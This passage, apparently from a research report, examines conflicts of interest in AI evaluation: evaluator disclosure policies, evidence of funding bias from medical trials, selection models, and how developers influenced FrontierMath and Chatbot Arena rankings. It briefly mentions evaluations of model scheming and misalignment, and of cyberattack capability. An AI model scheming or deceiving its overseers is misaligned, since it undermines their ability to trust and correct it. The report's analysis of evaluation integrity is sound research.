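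The criticism of the question is right, but AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts, which plainly covers a pending job offer. METR appears to have disclosed the job talks, because Bak-Coleman's source for them is METR's own report. The Cunningham example supports the criticism better, since the earlier job doesn't appear in the report's checklist. Hewitt's case raises a further problem, because someone who helped describe a model's risks may be slow to find that the description was wrong. A question about the past four years would catch the Cunningham and Hewitt cases, and one about current job talks would catch the third. Together they would add a few lines to each report. Disclosure wouldn't show whether a tie makes an evaluator more lenient or more critical, though, because a former employee may be harder on an old employer than a stranger would be.

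AEF-1 bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't bar the developer's rivals. OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator of Anthropic, provided the evaluator disclosed any shares that OpenAI held. This gap seems real, and adding a few words would easily close it. Goodfire is a weak example of the gap because nothing public suggests that Anthropic, which has invested in it, controls it. The investment would still require disclosure if Anthropic still holds the shares. American cardiology associations take a useful middle course between disclosure and a ban by letting an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer discuss a guideline but not vote on it.

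Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives shares to a sister, which no specific question on the checklist would catch. Transluce's own policy removes people from an evaluation if they have a significant financial interest in the developer, directly or through a spouse, the equivalent of a spouse, or a dependant. That list also leaves out sisters, as well as housemates, though staff must report potential conflicts more generally.

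**Donors' holdings.** Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The general requirement might cover a large donor with a large stake, but an evaluator could honestly decide that it doesn't. METR currently names many of its donors without listing what they own. Transluce reports the share of its revenue that comes from developers and their staff, but its policy doesn't commit it to reporting the holdings of other donors. Evaluators could easily add a line about any large investment in a developer held by a donor who provides more than, say, 5% of their budget.

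Disclosing that an evaluator hopes to be invited back wouldn't help readers tell one report from another, because almost every evaluator of unreleased models hopes for the same thing. The Forum's letter goes beyond disclosure. It asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and calls for funding arrangements that would survive such conclusions. But a company that wanted to drop a critic could usually give another reason. Public attention may offer some protection, since a developer that dismissed METR just after a harsh report would have to explain why.

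METR and Transluce had written down most of their answers before the second post appeared. Transluce refuses funding that would give a funder editorial control, doesn't hold shares in developers, and promises to disclose, alongside its findings, funding from a developer, its immediate competitors or their staff. METR says it mitigates conflicts where possible and discloses those that remain, and its fundraising post described it as "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". These policies address ties to the developer fairly well, but they do much less to address donors' investments or evaluators' hope of being invited back.

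### Bias and the appearance of bias

None of Bak-Coleman's examples shows an evaluator changing a finding because of a tie, and there is some evidence of evaluators acting independently. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic had the right to veto their review for METR or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, a disclosure that an evaluator trying to please its host would be unlikely to make.

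This evidence is fairly weak because it comes from the people whose independence is in question. An evaluator might also soften a conclusion, perhaps without noticing, before anyone at the company sees a draft.

There are also too few outside evaluations so far to show reliably whether evaluators with ties to a developer reach more reassuring conclusions. Suppose evaluators with ties reach a reassuring conclusion 90% of the time, and those without ties do so 80% of the time. A researcher would need around 200 reports from each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference, but the 75 system cards contain only about 166 outside evaluations in total. The two groups may also test different models for different risks, which would make the comparison harder.

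Bias can also arise when every evaluator is honest. Suppose ten equally competent evaluators differ in how readily they see danger in the same results. If a developer invites the three who worry least, each can report exactly what they believe and the public will still get a more reassuring picture than all ten would have given. Conflict of interest forms can't detect this, because the bias comes from whom the developer invites. The Forum's letter calls on companies to bring in several organisations with different viewpoints and let them publish their disagreements, which would help if someone other than the company chose the organisations.

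The appearance of a conflict is a separate matter and much easier to establish. METR's own policy has a good test for it. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman wants to apply that test to the whole network of donors and former colleagues. METR wrote it for the staff on a particular assessment, but a reasonable outsider who cares about an analyst's discussions about a job would probably care about a donor's shares too.

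Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, holds METR to the tougher standard used for accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted, and Gyges argues that the same rules would probably require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. The comparison is fair as far as appearances go, but METR's specialists would be much harder to replace than a conflicted accountant, because company accounts follow established rules and there are many accountants to choose from.

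The accounting comparison also shows why the appearance of independence matters more in AI evaluation than in a field with settled methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writing in a personal capacity while working at METR, points out that developers don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and that there is no agreed way to measure it. An evaluator's conclusion therefore rests largely on judgement. If anyone could rerun the test, it would matter less who paid for it. In METR's October assessment of Anthropic, readers couldn't see most of the strongest evidence, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) describes both Anthropic and OpenAI as seeking significant control over what evaluators publish. When a developer restricts what evaluators can show, readers have to rely more on the evaluators' independence.

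## Does the source of funding change what research finds?

Hardly anyone has tested whether developers' money changes the findings of AI evaluations. Medicine has much better evidence. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021) reports that researchers have published hundreds of studies of industry influence since the mid-1990s, typically comparing company-funded clinical trials with others. Medicine is well suited to such comparisons because most trial reports declare who paid, and trials of similar drugs often measure similar outcomes.

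### Drug and device trials

Cochrane, an organisation that specialises in summarising medical evidence, pooled this research in a 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. The review covers 75 papers, which by Sismondo's count compared more than 8,000 trials.

| Industry-sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
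| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured the product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Cochrane's reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for this figure, low for conclusions, and very low for harms.

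The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how well they randomised patients, followed them up or reported the outcomes they had measured. The sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Checking each study for the usual flaws would therefore not have explained why their findings differed.

One innocent explanation is that companies are good at picking winners. If a company pays for a large trial only after early tests have gone well, its trials will succeed more often even if everyone involved is scrupulously fair. Sismondo argues that bias is the only possible conclusion, but comparing two groups of existing trials can't rule this explanation out. (A randomised experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, which comes up later, gives better evidence on cause and effect.)

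Choosing to test better drugs can't explain everything, though. A better drug would improve both a study's results and its conclusions, but the two matched less often in sponsored studies than in others. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reviewed economic studies of cholesterol-lowering drugs. Every company-sponsored study in the review found the sponsor's own statin to be good value, even against competing statins, although two rival statins can't both be the better buy for the same patients at the same prices.

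The pattern doesn't appear everywhere. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, a plan for a new review, lists 11 earlier studies of surgery. Five found an association with sponsorship and six didn't. Only two of the 11 had searched for trials systematically, so this is weak evidence either way.

Adding a second funder may make results somewhat less likely to favour the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of trials with only industry funding and 80.1% of those with both industry and other funding. Favourable results probably attract citations, so both percentages are likely higher than for ordinary trials.

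### How funding can matter without fraud

Cochrane's finding about quality makes sense because bias can occur without bad methods. A sponsor can also affect what a field finds by choosing the questions, the comparisons, the studies to publish or the researchers to support.

The choice of question can mislead even when the research is sound. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, October 2025), a scholarly opinion article, notes that Coca-Cola funds extensive research on inactivity and obesity, and that tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. Inactivity and asbestos are harmful, so the studies can be sound and still draw attention away from the sponsor's product.

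Something similar may be happening in AI. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on pre-release work, such as testing and alignment (getting a model to behave as intended), and gave less attention than before to problems that appear in use, such as biased outputs. Research was also lacking on copyright, misinformation and addictive features, all subjects on which an unwelcome finding could cost a developer money. But developers also have a good reason to study a model before release, when they can most easily fix it, and counting topics can't show whether they chose their focus for that reason or to avoid unwelcome findings.

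Once the research question is set, a sponsor can still choose a flattering comparison. A drug trial might use a rival drug at an unsuitable dose, and an AI evaluation might use a rival model that the testers made little effort to get good results from. In the invented hacking test from the first section, the same model scored 30 or 68 depending on its tools and the number of attempts, so a developer could compare its own model's best-case score with a rival's one-attempt score.

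*The novelty exposed* (2026), a study of 40 technical reports on models with public weights, found that only eight had rerun the competing models under a single set-up. Twenty-two had copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. Copying is sometimes unavoidable, and it could favour either side. But a reader who isn't told which scores were copied can't tell how much of a gap in scores comes from the models and how much from the testing, which is what many disputes over benchmarks are about.

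Researchers even choose the threshold for statistical significance. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues contrast two studies of Facebook. An internal study of well-being accepted benefits at p < 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than 10% of the time. A later collaboration between academics and Facebook's owner, Meta, on the 2020 US election used a stricter rule that corrected for the number of outcomes tested. Leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after it. The researchers treated the effect as not significant, though it would have counted under the looser rule. But such corrections are good practice, and the studies came out more than a decade apart, so rising standards in social science could explain the contrast just as well.

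Selective publication is the best documented of these routes. Sismondo cites studies of antidepressant trials that companies had submitted to the American and Swedish regulators. Trials with positive results were much more likely to be published, and some were published several times. Even if every published trial had been flawless, the literature would have made the drugs look better than they were. Researchers could discover this because the regulators also held the unpublished trials. Outsiders usually have no full list of the tests a developer ran on a model, so they can't check a system card in the same way.

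### Holman and Bruner's model of selection

Of the ways a funder can influence findings, choosing the researchers requires the least interference. Holman and Bruner (2017) argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that industry funding can bias a whole field without corrupting anyone in it.

*Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) uses a class of heart drugs as its historical example. Some researchers believed that suppressing irregular heartbeats would help prevent heart attacks, while others were sceptical. Drug companies funded the believers, who were sincere and did nothing unethical. Thousands of patients had died by the time the drugs' dangers came to light, according to the paper.

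Holman and Bruner turned this story into a simulation. Twenty scientists can use either of two treatments, one that works 50% of the time and one that works 45% of the time, and they don't know which is better. The simulation then repeats these steps:

1. Each scientist uses the treatment that currently looks better to them. Their methods differ, so the same treatment succeeds more often for some scientists than for others.
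2. Scientists update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
3. A company funds the scientists whose methods favour its product by more than a set margin. Those scientists become more productive, so their results make up more of the evidence.
4. Some scientists leave the field and new ones enter.

The community moves away from the better treatment even though no scientist misreports anything or changes methods to please the company. The effect is larger when methods are more diverse, because the company can then choose from more scientists with extreme methods. This is a problem for philosophers of science who have recommended diversity as a protection against bias.

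Holman and Bruner also tried adding a public funder that rewards merit, but this made matters worse because scientists with company money had produced more and so looked more deserving. A public funder that ignored company-funded work helped, but in practice it would need to know which work companies had funded.

A real company doesn't know in advance whose methods will suit it, so Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto built a version with 100 scientists in which the company learns by trial and error, becoming more likely to fund people whose earlier results suited it. After 400 rounds, the company had often prevented agreement on the truth, and if methods were diverse enough, it could bring about agreement on the opposite. When all the money came from a funder that chose at random, the scientists came to believe the truth. When both funders were active, agreement on the truth took longer and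 sometimes never came.

In this version, an average scientist's experiment supports the true hypothesis 55% of the time, and over many rounds scientists come to believe whatever most of the results support. To succeed, the company only has to get the average among funded scientists below 50%. If it could fund exactly the half of the community whose methods suited it best, and methods followed a bell curve, the average of that half would be about 0.8 standard deviations below the overall average. A standard deviation of a little over six percentage points across scientists would then be enough.

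This version probably makes the company's task too easy, because scientists without funding contribute no results and nobody discounts a result because of who paid for it. In reality, people do discount such results when they know about the funding. The simulations show that selection could distort a field, but they can't show how often it does. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) describes how a company could also combine selection with publicity, by funding scientists who already use favourable methods and then circulating their favourable results to policymakers.

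### Ten honest groups and one developer

In AI evaluation, a developer could make this kind of selection through access instead of grants. Suppose ten honest groups test a model whose true score is 50. Some work harder than others to draw out its best performance, so their scores are 41, 43, 45 and so on up to 59, with an average of 50. The developer then lets only the five groups that reported the highest scores keep their access. When those five test the next model, whose true score is also 50, they report 51, 53, 55, 57 and 59, and the published average rises to 55.

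No group has distorted its numbers. The results even look more trustworthy, because the five remaining groups agree more closely than the original ten did. The usual 95% confidence interval from the five scores is about 51 to 59, which excludes the true value.

The example works only if the differences between groups persist from one test to the next. If the ten scores had differed only by luck, the chosen five would average about 50 the next time, and the developer would have gained nothing. Real differences probably come from both luck and lasting features such as a group's software, budget and habits, so the shift would probably be smaller than five points.

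The developer also needn't intend any of this. Its staff might invite back the groups that seemed most skilled, and a group that gets a high score out of a model looks skilled. Choosing groups by lottery would avoid the problem. Five groups drawn at random would average 50 over many draws, though any one draw would typically be about two points too high or too low.

### Evidence from technology research

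Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues argue in their Perspective that companies are already shaping research on their technology. Besides the routes above, they describe companies burying internal findings or restricting the data that outsiders can see. For example, four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children in virtual reality. Meta has responded that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

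The most relevant example for AI evaluation is Meta's collaboration with academics on the 2020 election. Meta had to approve every experimental design, and the project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content on the platform during the study period. The academics may therefore have studied a version of Facebook with less harmful content than usual, and the reviewers of their papers didn't know about the measures.

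Cases like these are good evidence that companies sometimes suppress or shape research, but poor evidence of how often, because many came to light through leaks and disputes, which tend to expose the worst behaviour. The paper's inference that much more remains hidden is plausible but hard to check. The paper says little about AI. It notes that AI companies promote benefits such as better crop yields and medical diagnoses, and it cites the case of Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google after a dispute over a paper on problems with large language models.

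For *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors with recent funding from, collaboration with or employment at Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but a reader could have identified a tie from only 20%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties. The definition of a tie is broad enough to include an author who had recently written one unrelated paper with a Microsoft employee.

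The papers with industry ties also differed in subject. They were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. One would expect this if companies preferred research that blamed users, but the data can't show whether companies changed researchers' interests or supported researchers whose interests already suited them. The study also didn't test whether papers with ties reached different findings on the same question.

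There is even less direct evidence from AI papers. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched 10,772 papers from three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019. About 15–20% of the purely academic papers thanked a company in their acknowledgements, but only three of the 10,772 papers contained an explicit conflict of interest statement. Industry papers used terms related to social impact at least as often as academic ones, which counts against the idea that company researchers avoid the subject, although a word search can't measure how critical a paper is.

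Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing and found that about 28% had an industry author. They treated every such paper as having a conflict of interest but did not test whether these conflicts affect what researchers report, leaving that to future work. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* reports that papers funded by large technology companies are cited more often, which measures their influence rather than their accuracy.

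None of these studies compares what funded and independent researchers conclude about the same model, the comparison that would matter most here. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) still lists when, why and how evaluators can be swayed as a question for further research. A reasonable test would give evaluators with and without ties to a developer the same version of a model and the same budget, then have their conclusions rated by people who don't know who funded each evaluation. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that developers' money biases AI evaluations rests mostly on analogy with other industries.

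### How far the analogy with medicine holds

In medicine, a sponsor usually does much more than pay for a trial. According to Sismondo, drug companies and their contractors design, analyse and write up most company-sponsored trials, and 70–75% of the industry's spending on trials goes to contract research firms rather than independent researchers. Cochrane's figures are therefore more relevant to the tests that developers run for their own system cards than to those run by an outside evaluator that receives free tokens and writes its own report.

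Findings about AI should be easier to correct than findings about drugs, because outsiders can rerun many of the tests once a model is on sale, whereas repeating a drug trial can take years. But AI is worse off in other ways, because it lacks medicine's habit of declaring funding and its standard outcome measures.

The larger difference is what the sponsor wants. A drug company wants its trials to show that a drug works and is safe, and both findings help to sell it. A developer wants high scores for customers and low danger ratings for regulators, and sometimes the two depend on the same ability. A model that is good at finding software flaws, for example, is useful to both security teams and criminals. In the example above, the developer could use the five highest-scoring groups in its sales material and the five lowest in its risk report, and so publish averages of 55 and 45 for the same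 model.

Evidence from medicine can't settle which of these pressures is stronger. The closest medical counterpart to a danger rating is a result about harms, and Cochrane's estimate for harms comes from only four papers. Its confidence interval runs from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies might be about a third less likely than others to report reassuring results on harms, or almost three times as likely.

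### Can alarming results serve a developer?

Critics of AI companies often prefer the comparison with tobacco, where the direction of bias was clear. In the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023), the public health professor David Michaels traces the modern strategy of manufacturing uncertainty to the tobacco industry, which stated in an internal memo that "doubt is our product". The industry sent doctors a newsletter with stories such as "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men". But Michaels doesn't object to all industry money. He praises the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with balanced funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry. By that standard, a company's control over the research is a bigger problem than its money.

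*Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) compares AI companies to tobacco companies but acknowledges that tobacco companies denied their product was dangerous, while some leaders of AI companies talk about the dangers of theirs. Hiscott also offers the cynical reading that these leaders emphasise or even overstate the risks so that regulators will treat them as the only people able to manage those risks.

Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming test results can benefit developers. A finding that a model can scheme or help with a cyberattack is also evidence that it is highly capable, which helps a company that claims to be close to human-level AI. The developer can promote such findings by featuring them in system cards and by choosing how to give evaluators access. Outside evaluators have a similar incentive even if no developer pays them, because frightening results get more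 media attention. Leicht adds that a model that misbehaves 1% of the time makes almost as good a headline as one that misbehaves 50% of the time.

I think this argument is right about the incentive but proves less than people sometimes take it to.

 

An alarming result helps a developer only while it places few burdens on the developer. Leicht's argument depends on the fact that no jurisdiction at the time required a model to achieve particular results before release. If a rule obliges a developer to add safeguards, delay a launch or answer to a regulator after a dangerous score, the developer has a reason to prefer a lower score, at least for the abilities that the rule covers.

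A finding that suits a developer can still be true. Anthropic may have benefited from the news that Mythos Preview could complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, but AISI, not Anthropic, designed and ran those tests. A developer's gain from a result is a reason to look for outside confirmation, but not to assume that the result is wrong.

An accusation of bias also can't be disproved if people treat reassuring results as concealment and alarming ones as marketing. Researchers could test for exaggeration and concealment by comparing a developer's danger scores with those of outsiders who test the same version of the model with similar effort. The developer's scores should tend to be higher if it exaggerates danger and lower if it conceals danger. Researchers would need to make this comparison separately for each developer and each type of danger, because either pattern could hold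 for one developer and not another, or for hacking and not biology.

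## How have developers influenced benchmarks and leaderboards?

Comparing a developer's scores with those measured by outsiders works only if the developer has no influence over the test. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, one of the hardest mathematics benchmarks, and owned its questions. It then announced a record score on the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the questions didn't know OpenAI was involved.

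### FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and could see all of them, along with the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI would withhold. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI's rivals therefore couldn't study the problems as OpenAI could.

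The contract also barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI publicly without permission. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November announcement but got it only in time for the launch of OpenAI's o3 model in December. It then disclosed the funding but not the ownership or the access. It explained those only after a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the arrangement. Epoch AI was responsible for some of the secrecy. It acknowledged that the contract would have let it tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying.

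Some people suspected that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems. Nobody has shown that it did, and Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was accurate but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it ran its own test on the withheld problems. A promise not to train on a benchmark also doesn't rule out other uses that benefit a developer, such as choosing between versions of a model.

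The economist Paul Romer thought the withheld set was too weak a safeguard because OpenAI would still have the questions for its 50 problems. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. Epoch AI later added a harder set, Tier 4, and withheld both the questions and solutions for 20 of its problems. It now discloses OpenAI's access alongside its results. The table gives the figures from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* for an OpenAI model that held the record at the time.

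| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Private problems | 290 | 48 |
| Questions OpenAI has | 290 | 28 |
| Solutions OpenAI has | 237 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, where OpenAI has the solution | 52% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, where it doesn't | 42% | 55% |

The two gaps point in opposite directions, and Epoch AI found neither statistically significant. But with only 53 withheld solutions in Tiers 1–3, a real advantage of ten percentage points would produce a significant gap only about one time in four, so this check would detect a large benefit from access but could easily miss a modest one. Tier 4 is the cleaner comparison, and there GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems OpenAI hadn't seen. Similarly, five of the eight Tier 4 problems that GPT-5 Pro, an earlier model, solved over two runs were among the 20 withheld.

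Errors in the problems turned out to be a bigger concern than OpenAI's access. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, fixed 135 problems and dropped 12, which together made up 42% of the benchmark. All the scores in the table predate those corrections. The errors offer a way to look for memorisation, because a model that had learned the official solutions would sometimes repeat a wrong official answer.

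The current version of FrontierMath has 338 problems. The rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* let a model run Python code and use up to a million tokens per problem, including the text it reads, but require it to submit an answer once it reaches 660,000. By September 2026 models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Scores that high leave little room to distinguish the best models, regardless of who has seen the questions.

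Epoch AI has funded a newer benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, differently, with support from a Schmidt Sciences grant. Its questions are ones that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, so there are initially no solutions for a sponsor to see. Companies can pay to use the programs that check proposed answers, which Epoch AI promises to offer to everyone on the same terms, without exclusive deals. OpenAI has paid to use one of these programs, but it can't buy the kind of exclusive access it had to the original benchmark.

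### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, is a leaderboard that began at the University of California, Berkeley in 2023. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

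*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model under code names and had to publish a score only for the version they released. Meta tested 27 such versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten. The researchers found no private versions from academic labs.

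Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard and had complained that Arena showed its models to voters too rarely. They disclosed this. Their ties to Cohere are a good reason to check their numbers, which Arena's operators did.

The version of Llama 4 that did well on the leaderboard wasn't the one Meta released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made clear that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They released more than 2,000 of the entry's contests for inspection and added the public version to the leaderboard.

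### Why the best of several scores is too high

Publishing only the best score inflates the result even if every version of a model is equally good. Suppose a model's true score is 1,200, and each test is equally likely, by chance, to come out 10 points too high or 10 points too low. One test gives 1,200 on average. If the developer runs two tests and publishes the better one, the score is 1,210 unless both come out low, which happens a quarter of the time. The average published score is 0.75 × 1,210 + 0.25 × 1,190 = 1,205. With five tests, at least one comes out high 31 times in 32, and the average rises to about 1,209.

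Luck on a real leaderboard is closer to a bell curve, so the best score keeps rising as a developer adds versions. The next table shows the estimated average gain from luck alone, assuming equally good versions, opponents of the same strength and no ties.

| Versions tested | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 13 | 7 |
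| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

These gains are much smaller than the paper's most striking estimate, that testing ten versions adds about 100 points. Elsewhere, Singh and colleagues estimate that testing 20 adds about 50. Both figures come from simulations and depend on how much the simulated versions differ. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily, and it estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is close to the 14 in the table, so Arena seems to be right on this point.

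A gain of 11 points can still change the rankings. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena correctly replied that the gap was ordinary noise because the scores' margins of error overlapped, but a developer can exploit that noise by publishing only the higher score.

Real differences between versions matter too. When the researchers submitted two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 38 points apart, with nine models in between. Arena argues that it's good to help developers find their best version, and if the developer then releases that version, its higher score is partly earned. But the best version for Arena's voters may not be the best for other users. A developer allowed 27 tries also has an advantage over one that makes only one. Arena says any provider could test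 as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that Cohere itself had tested nine, counting image models. Singh and colleagues suspected that only some companies knew about the option. Arena had published a policy on unreleased models in March 2024, so the practice wasn't secret, but some companies may not have understood how many versions they could submit.

### Who gets the voters' questions

Contests also produce data that developers can use to improve their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models had received a combined 29.7%. Arena disputed the paper's figures for open models, putting their share at 40.9%. Most of the difference is due to definitions, because the paper counts fully open-source models separately. Those models received another 8.9%, bringing the total for both groups to 38.6%.

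The imbalance had several causes. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in 34% of contests, while no model from the startup Reka exceeded 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. A company that runs its model on its own servers also sees every question Arena sends, whereas one that relies on another firm's servers could request only 20% of the data on its models. Arena had also stopped showing 205 models almost entirely, though it officially listed only 47 as retired.

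To measure how much the data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on different data mixtures. On a test called ArenaHard, the copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a Llama model, while the copy trained on a mixture with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, didn't improve. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't demonstrate a gain on the live leaderboard. The experiment does show that Arena data can improve a model's performance on Arena-style questions without making it better in general. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, an analysis published by the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, reports that developers have already trained on Arena chats, giving Google's Gemma models as an example.

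### What the operators changed

Willison was disappointed by the operators' first response, which stressed that they published only the released model's score. The paper had criticised this practice because it hides the weaker scores from the public.

LMArena (2025) revised its policy that May. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, the winner's score would be provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. New votes dilute the lucky ones but don't remove the bias at once. If the best of 27 versions starts 13 points too high after 3,000 votes, adding 2,000 fair votes leaves it about 8 points too high. The provisional label also didn't apply to a developer that tested exactly ten versions, for which the table shows an expected gain of 10 points. LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models and all the votes behind the leaderboard.

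Arena tightened its rules further in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). Every model that a developer has tested anonymously now gets a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive. Arena also addresses the Llama 4 problem by requiring any developer that wants a score before general release to confirm in writing that it will release the same model it tested. If the two differ, Arena removes the model.

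Developers can still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw any of them. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit, such as three versions at a time, and for permanent publication of every score. A smaller step would be to publish just the number of versions tested, which readers could use to estimate how much of a narrow lead might be luck.

### Companies that rank their own customers

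Arena now sells evaluations to the developers it ranks and to other businesses. It launched the service in September 2025 and reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). Its chief executive has acknowledged that the revenue depends on use and isn't recurring, so an unhappy customer could buy less.

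Nothing public shows that paying Arena raises a model's rank. Voters don't see the models' names until they have voted, and Arena has published the code that turns votes into scores. The more likely advantage is the detailed analysis customers get of what Arena's users prefer, which could help them build models that those users rank more highly. A public list of customers with dates, similar to Epoch AI's list of clients, would let outsiders check whether models tend to rise in the rankings after their developers start paying.

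Smaller leaderboards face the same conflict. Design Arena, which uses similar blind votes, depends mainly on payments from the labs it ranks, according to *Design Arena conflict of interest*, a note from the investment research firm Sacra.

Scale AI's position is different because it ranks models and has also sold training data to their developers. For its SEAL leaderboard, its own experts write secret questions and judge the answers. The secrecy makes it harder for developers to train on the test than it would be with a public benchmark. But *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* points out that OpenAI and Cohere were among Scale AI's customers, and that a company's annotators might prefer models trained on answers like their own, even if everyone acts in good faith.

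The analysis simulated this with two imaginary data companies, one using GPT-4o as its annotator and the other using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each annotator answered 10,000 prompts, and the researchers trained one model on each set of answers. The annotators then judged both models on about 800 new questions. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers 51% of the time, while Claude preferred that model 39% of the time. Changing the judge moved each model's rating by about 44 points, enough to reorder a close leaderboard.

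This is evidence that the mechanism can work, but weak evidence of how large the effect is at Scale AI, because the judges were AI models, which tend to favour text resembling their own. A large group of human experts would have more varied tastes. The analysis didn't test whether SEAL favours Scale AI's customers. The analysis proposes that evaluators publish their financial ties to developers and separate the staff who sell data from those who judge models, as financial firms separate departments with conflicting interests. Using different people to write training data and to judge the answers would reduce the bias most directly.

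### Benchmarks that developers build

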